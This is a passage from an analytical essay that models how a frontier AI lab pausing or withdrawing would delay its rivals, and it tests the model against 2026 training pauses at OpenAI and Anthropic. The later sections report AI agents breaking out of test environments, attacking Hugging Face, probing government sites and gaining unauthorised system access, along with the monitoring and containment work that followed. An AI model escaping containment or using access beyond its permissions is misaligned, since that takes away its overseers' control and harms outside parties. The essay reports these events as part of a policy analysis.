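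| Goes bankrupt; rivals train on its chips after 10 months | 1.7 | 0.7 | −1.5 |
| Stops training but keeps its chips and customers | 3.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Turns all its compute to safety research | 4.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The last row assumes serving Anthropic's customers takes up a fifth of the rivals' research compute for a year, until the rivals can buy more. A negative number means the rivals would reach a given level sooner than Anthropic would have. This could happen if they had both its knowledge and its chips, though the formula may overestimate the benefit because it ignores the work of combining two research programmes.

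If Anthropic closes or goes bankrupt, knowledge limits rivals more than compute does. Getting the chips earlier saves them a month or less, while having full knowledge saves more than three months. If Anthropic keeps its chips and customers, the gap is smaller: chips save 2.5 months and knowledge saves 3.2. Chips would matter more in that case if a were above 0.5. If Anthropic moves everything to safety research, compute limits rivals slightly more than knowledge does, because they have to serve the extra customers with chips they already own.

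A sale doesn't fit the formula well. If a rival bought the whole lab, kept the staff and completed the purchase in six months, the rival would stop losing pace at that point. The delay after two years would be less than half a month, even if the buyer's research compute rose by only 30%.

### Where such estimates go wrong

Counting inference compute as research compute makes the estimated delay too short. In the earlier example of a lab with 3 million chips, rivals with 5 million research chips appear to gain 60%, but they gain only 40% once they have to serve the departed lab's customers. With the round numbers, this correction raises the delay from 3.0 months to 4.1. The mistake can be caught by adding up the whole field's research compute before and after the withdrawal. If the total rises, the estimate probably leaves out the compute needed to serve those customers.

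Treating the extra compute as a permanent 50% understates the delay, because the rival's own fleet keeps growing. Chips that equal half of a rival's research fleet when they arrive will equal only an eighth of it a year later if the fleet grows fourfold. With the round numbers, a rival that took over only installed chips would face a delay of 5.1 months, compared with 3.5 if the extra compute stayed at 50%. To keep it at 50%, the rival would also have to take over the departed lab's orders for new chips, so that the added compute grew as fast as its own fleet.

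The lead isn't fixed either. Google's jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index between early September and late October 2026 was as large as the frontier's usual gain in six or seven months. If one rival model can change the estimated lead by several months, the estimate depends mostly on when someone measured the gap.

It is also easy to count the lead and the private ideas behind it twice. L is the time a runner-up needs to match the leader's present capability, and it already includes the time to recover the methods that produced it. A threefold advantage from private methods takes a runner-up about four months to close. Someone who added that to an L of four months would get a delay of 7.5 months instead of 3.5. (If L comes from public scores, though, methods that the lab hasn't yet used in a released model are a genuine addition.)

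Many estimates also leave out the research that AI systems already do. If people do all the research, 50% more compute might raise a rival's pace by only 14%, and the delay in the first example would be 4.1 months. If AI does half of the research, the gain could be 36%, because the extra chips also run more AI researchers, and the delay would be 0.6 months. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so a gap equal to four months of progress at the old pace equals only about two months at the new one. An estimate that uses a pace from 2024 or 2025 may have missed these effects.

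The delay could also be longer if the leader's best internal models would have sped up its research more than rivals' models sped up theirs. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that the leader would have advanced steadily. If the leader would have moved 10% faster than that, every delay calculated over a two-year period would be 2.4 months longer.

### What a tenfold cut in compute would do

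The formula is most reliable for moderate changes in compute. If all the leading labs stopped and only labs with about a tenth of their compute carried on, the change would be much larger. Simulations with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI might automate AI research, suggest that a tenfold cut in a company's R&D compute would slow its progress about sixfold (80% range 3.5 to 8), so two years of progress would take about twelve.

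R&D compute here includes the compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for final training runs, and the company cuts all three in proportion. Its capability depends on the effective compute it has built up, which means past training weighted by how good its methods were at the time. A tenfold cut reduces how much effective compute the company can add each month, so progress at first falls to a tenth of its old rate, though the existing model stays as capable as it was.

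Progress then partly recovers. The company keeps improving its methods, though more slowly, and each operation it spends on training becomes more valuable. Because it now needs better methods to reach any given capability, it also runs into harder research problems earlier. The lasting slowdown is

N = 10^(β/(1 + β)) × R^(1/(1 + β))

where R is the factor by which research effort falls, and β describes how quickly new improvements get harder to find. If they don't get harder at all, β is 0 and progress slows only as much as research does. If they get harder very quickly, β is very large and progress slows by nearly the full factor of ten. With a equal to 0.4, a tenfold cut reduces research effort by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5. If β is 1, the slowdown is then the square root of 25, or fivefold.

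The simpler formula would give a slowdown of only 2.5, because it treats compute as useful only for research. Multiplying a company's whole stock of past training by its current efficiency also underestimates the slowdown, because it assumes that each new method improves models trained years ago. Dividing that stock by ten overestimates the slowdown by assuming that the company has to throw away its best model.

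The value of *a* in the delay formula would have to be about 0.78 for a tenfold cut in compute to produce a sixfold slowdown. With that value, 50% more compute reduces the delay in the first example to 0.4 months. This probably underestimates the delay after a withdrawal in 2026, because the simulations hold compute constant after the change, while labs' fleets are growing fast. When fleets are growing, extra compute works more like a head start.

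The capability scale from Ho and colleagues provides a rough check. On that scale, 50% more training compute immediately adds about a month and a half of progress. If the extra compute also makes methods improve 20% faster, the rival's overall pace rises by about 11%, since methods account for slightly more than half of progress at the frontier. Over 18 months, these two effects reduce the delay from 6.4 months to 3.2. This is close to the original 3.5, so an a of 0.4 seems reasonable for a moderate transfer. That value would be a poor estimate if only much smaller labs remained.

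### Whether a paused leader loses its lead for good

A lab that pauses and then resumes may lose less time than the pause lasted. AI Impacts, a research group, compares two simple possibilities in *Cruxes for overhang*. In one, possible progress follows an underlying curve, and a lab that resumes training returns to it quickly. In the other, the lab resumes at its old pace, so it is delayed by exactly the length of the pause. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

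Suppose a leader is two months ahead of its rival and pauses for four months. It will be two months behind if it recovers none of the lost time, level if it recovers half, and soon two months ahead again if it recovers all of it. How much it can recover matters for a conditional pause like Irving's, in which a lab plans to start training again if nobody follows.

AI Impacts asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if a lab had used the same compute in 2018. If methods improve between threefold and sixfold a year, the same compute would have been about 240 to 7,800 times less effective five years earlier. A paused lab therefore can't catch up just by buying chips, because it also needs the methods that people would have developed in the meantime. A lab that pauses alone can learn new methods from its rivals' papers and products, but if every lab stopped its research, there would be none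 to copy.

Lost practice is harder to recover. AI Impacts argues that a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the lab had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. A paused lab may also lose revenue, customer data, and researchers who want to work at the frontier. These losses make the lab less likely to catch up completely. They also suggest that a lab has a better chance of recovering if it keeps selling its models while it pauses training than if it withdraws them too.

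### OpenAI's August pause

In 2026 both leading labs stopped some of their training for a few weeks, which offers a limited test of these ideas. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

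OpenAI kept using some of its chips during the pause for smaller training runs, evaluations, and other research and product work, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It moved its research into more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also describes a shift of resources towards safety, but OpenAI hasn't said how many chips were involved. Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than three hours of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026.

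The August pause had no obvious effect on OpenAI's releases. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, although OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. A lab in that position could easily use spare research chips to serve customers, so a longer pause in training might have freed very little hardware for rivals.

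The new safeguards may delay research more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. If half of a lab's research compute is monitored inference, the lab needs 10% more compute to do the same research and, with a = 0.4, moves about 3.7% more slowly. Over two years, that is a delay of 0.9 months, about twice as long as the two-week pause. Rivals that adopted similar monitoring would slow down too.

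### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI stopped again, this time more widely, after an agent in a training run found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped that run, and then all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models.

OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which makes it eleven days. The wider halt may have lasted only six days, since Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to impose it to Friday 25 September. Someone who relied on headlines could count nearly five weeks, because Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared on 24 October, a day after OpenAI's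 post *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes the company using its strongest models to attack its own containment.

### Anthropic's partial pause

Anthropic slowed part of its own training in August. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, it spent several weeks without training its unreleased models on the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of practice tasks). Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

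Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, didn't report this pause until 2 September, when most of it was already over. On 14 August Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since the company had stopped only some kinds of training. But anyone measuring how a rival's pause affected progress in August would have assumed that Anthropic was working at full speed.

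Anthropic had made a larger change in April, when it stopped altering its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that managed them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security.

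This didn't prevent the speed-up that METR found. The April work may have delayed the company by several weeks, but some of it was repair that the company would have had to do eventually, and better environments probably made later training more productive. This is some evidence for AI Impacts' first possibility, in which a lab recovers the time it lost, but it is weak because nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have gone without the interruption.

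### Why these pauses test the formula only weakly

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, while OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The models can't have been a response to the August pause, because a lab needs more time than that to plan, train and test a model. In late October, OpenAI was level with Anthropic on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but no disadvantage is visible in these scores.

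A delay from these pauses would be hard to see even if it were real. The frontier has been rising by about 1.4 points a month on this index. If a lab makes no progress during a pause and never catches up, a two-week pause leaves it about 0.6 points lower than it would have been, and an eleven-day pause about 0.5 points lower. OpenAI held back its largest run for at least four weeks if it was ready to start when the attack happened in July, but four weeks would still lower its score by only about 1.3 points. By comparison, ordinary releases changed Google's score by nine points within two months.

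The pauses also left most of the formula untested. Because OpenAI kept its chips, the pauses provide no evidence about T or x, or about how a rival would respond to extra compute. A rival couldn't have used the chips anyway, since it would need one to three months to serve customers from a closed lab's data centres and longer to train there. OpenAI's staff, products and papers all remained, so k was probably close to zero. The pauses are mainly evidence about whether a lab can resume quickly, and both labs did.

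In a more useful test, a leading lab would stop for long enough to lose at least two or three months while its closest rivals carried on as usual. Even then, outsiders would need to know what had stopped and how the lab was using its chips. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". If labs published the kind of compute figures that Dean and Larsen propose, a pause would be easier to verify and its effect on progress easier to measure.
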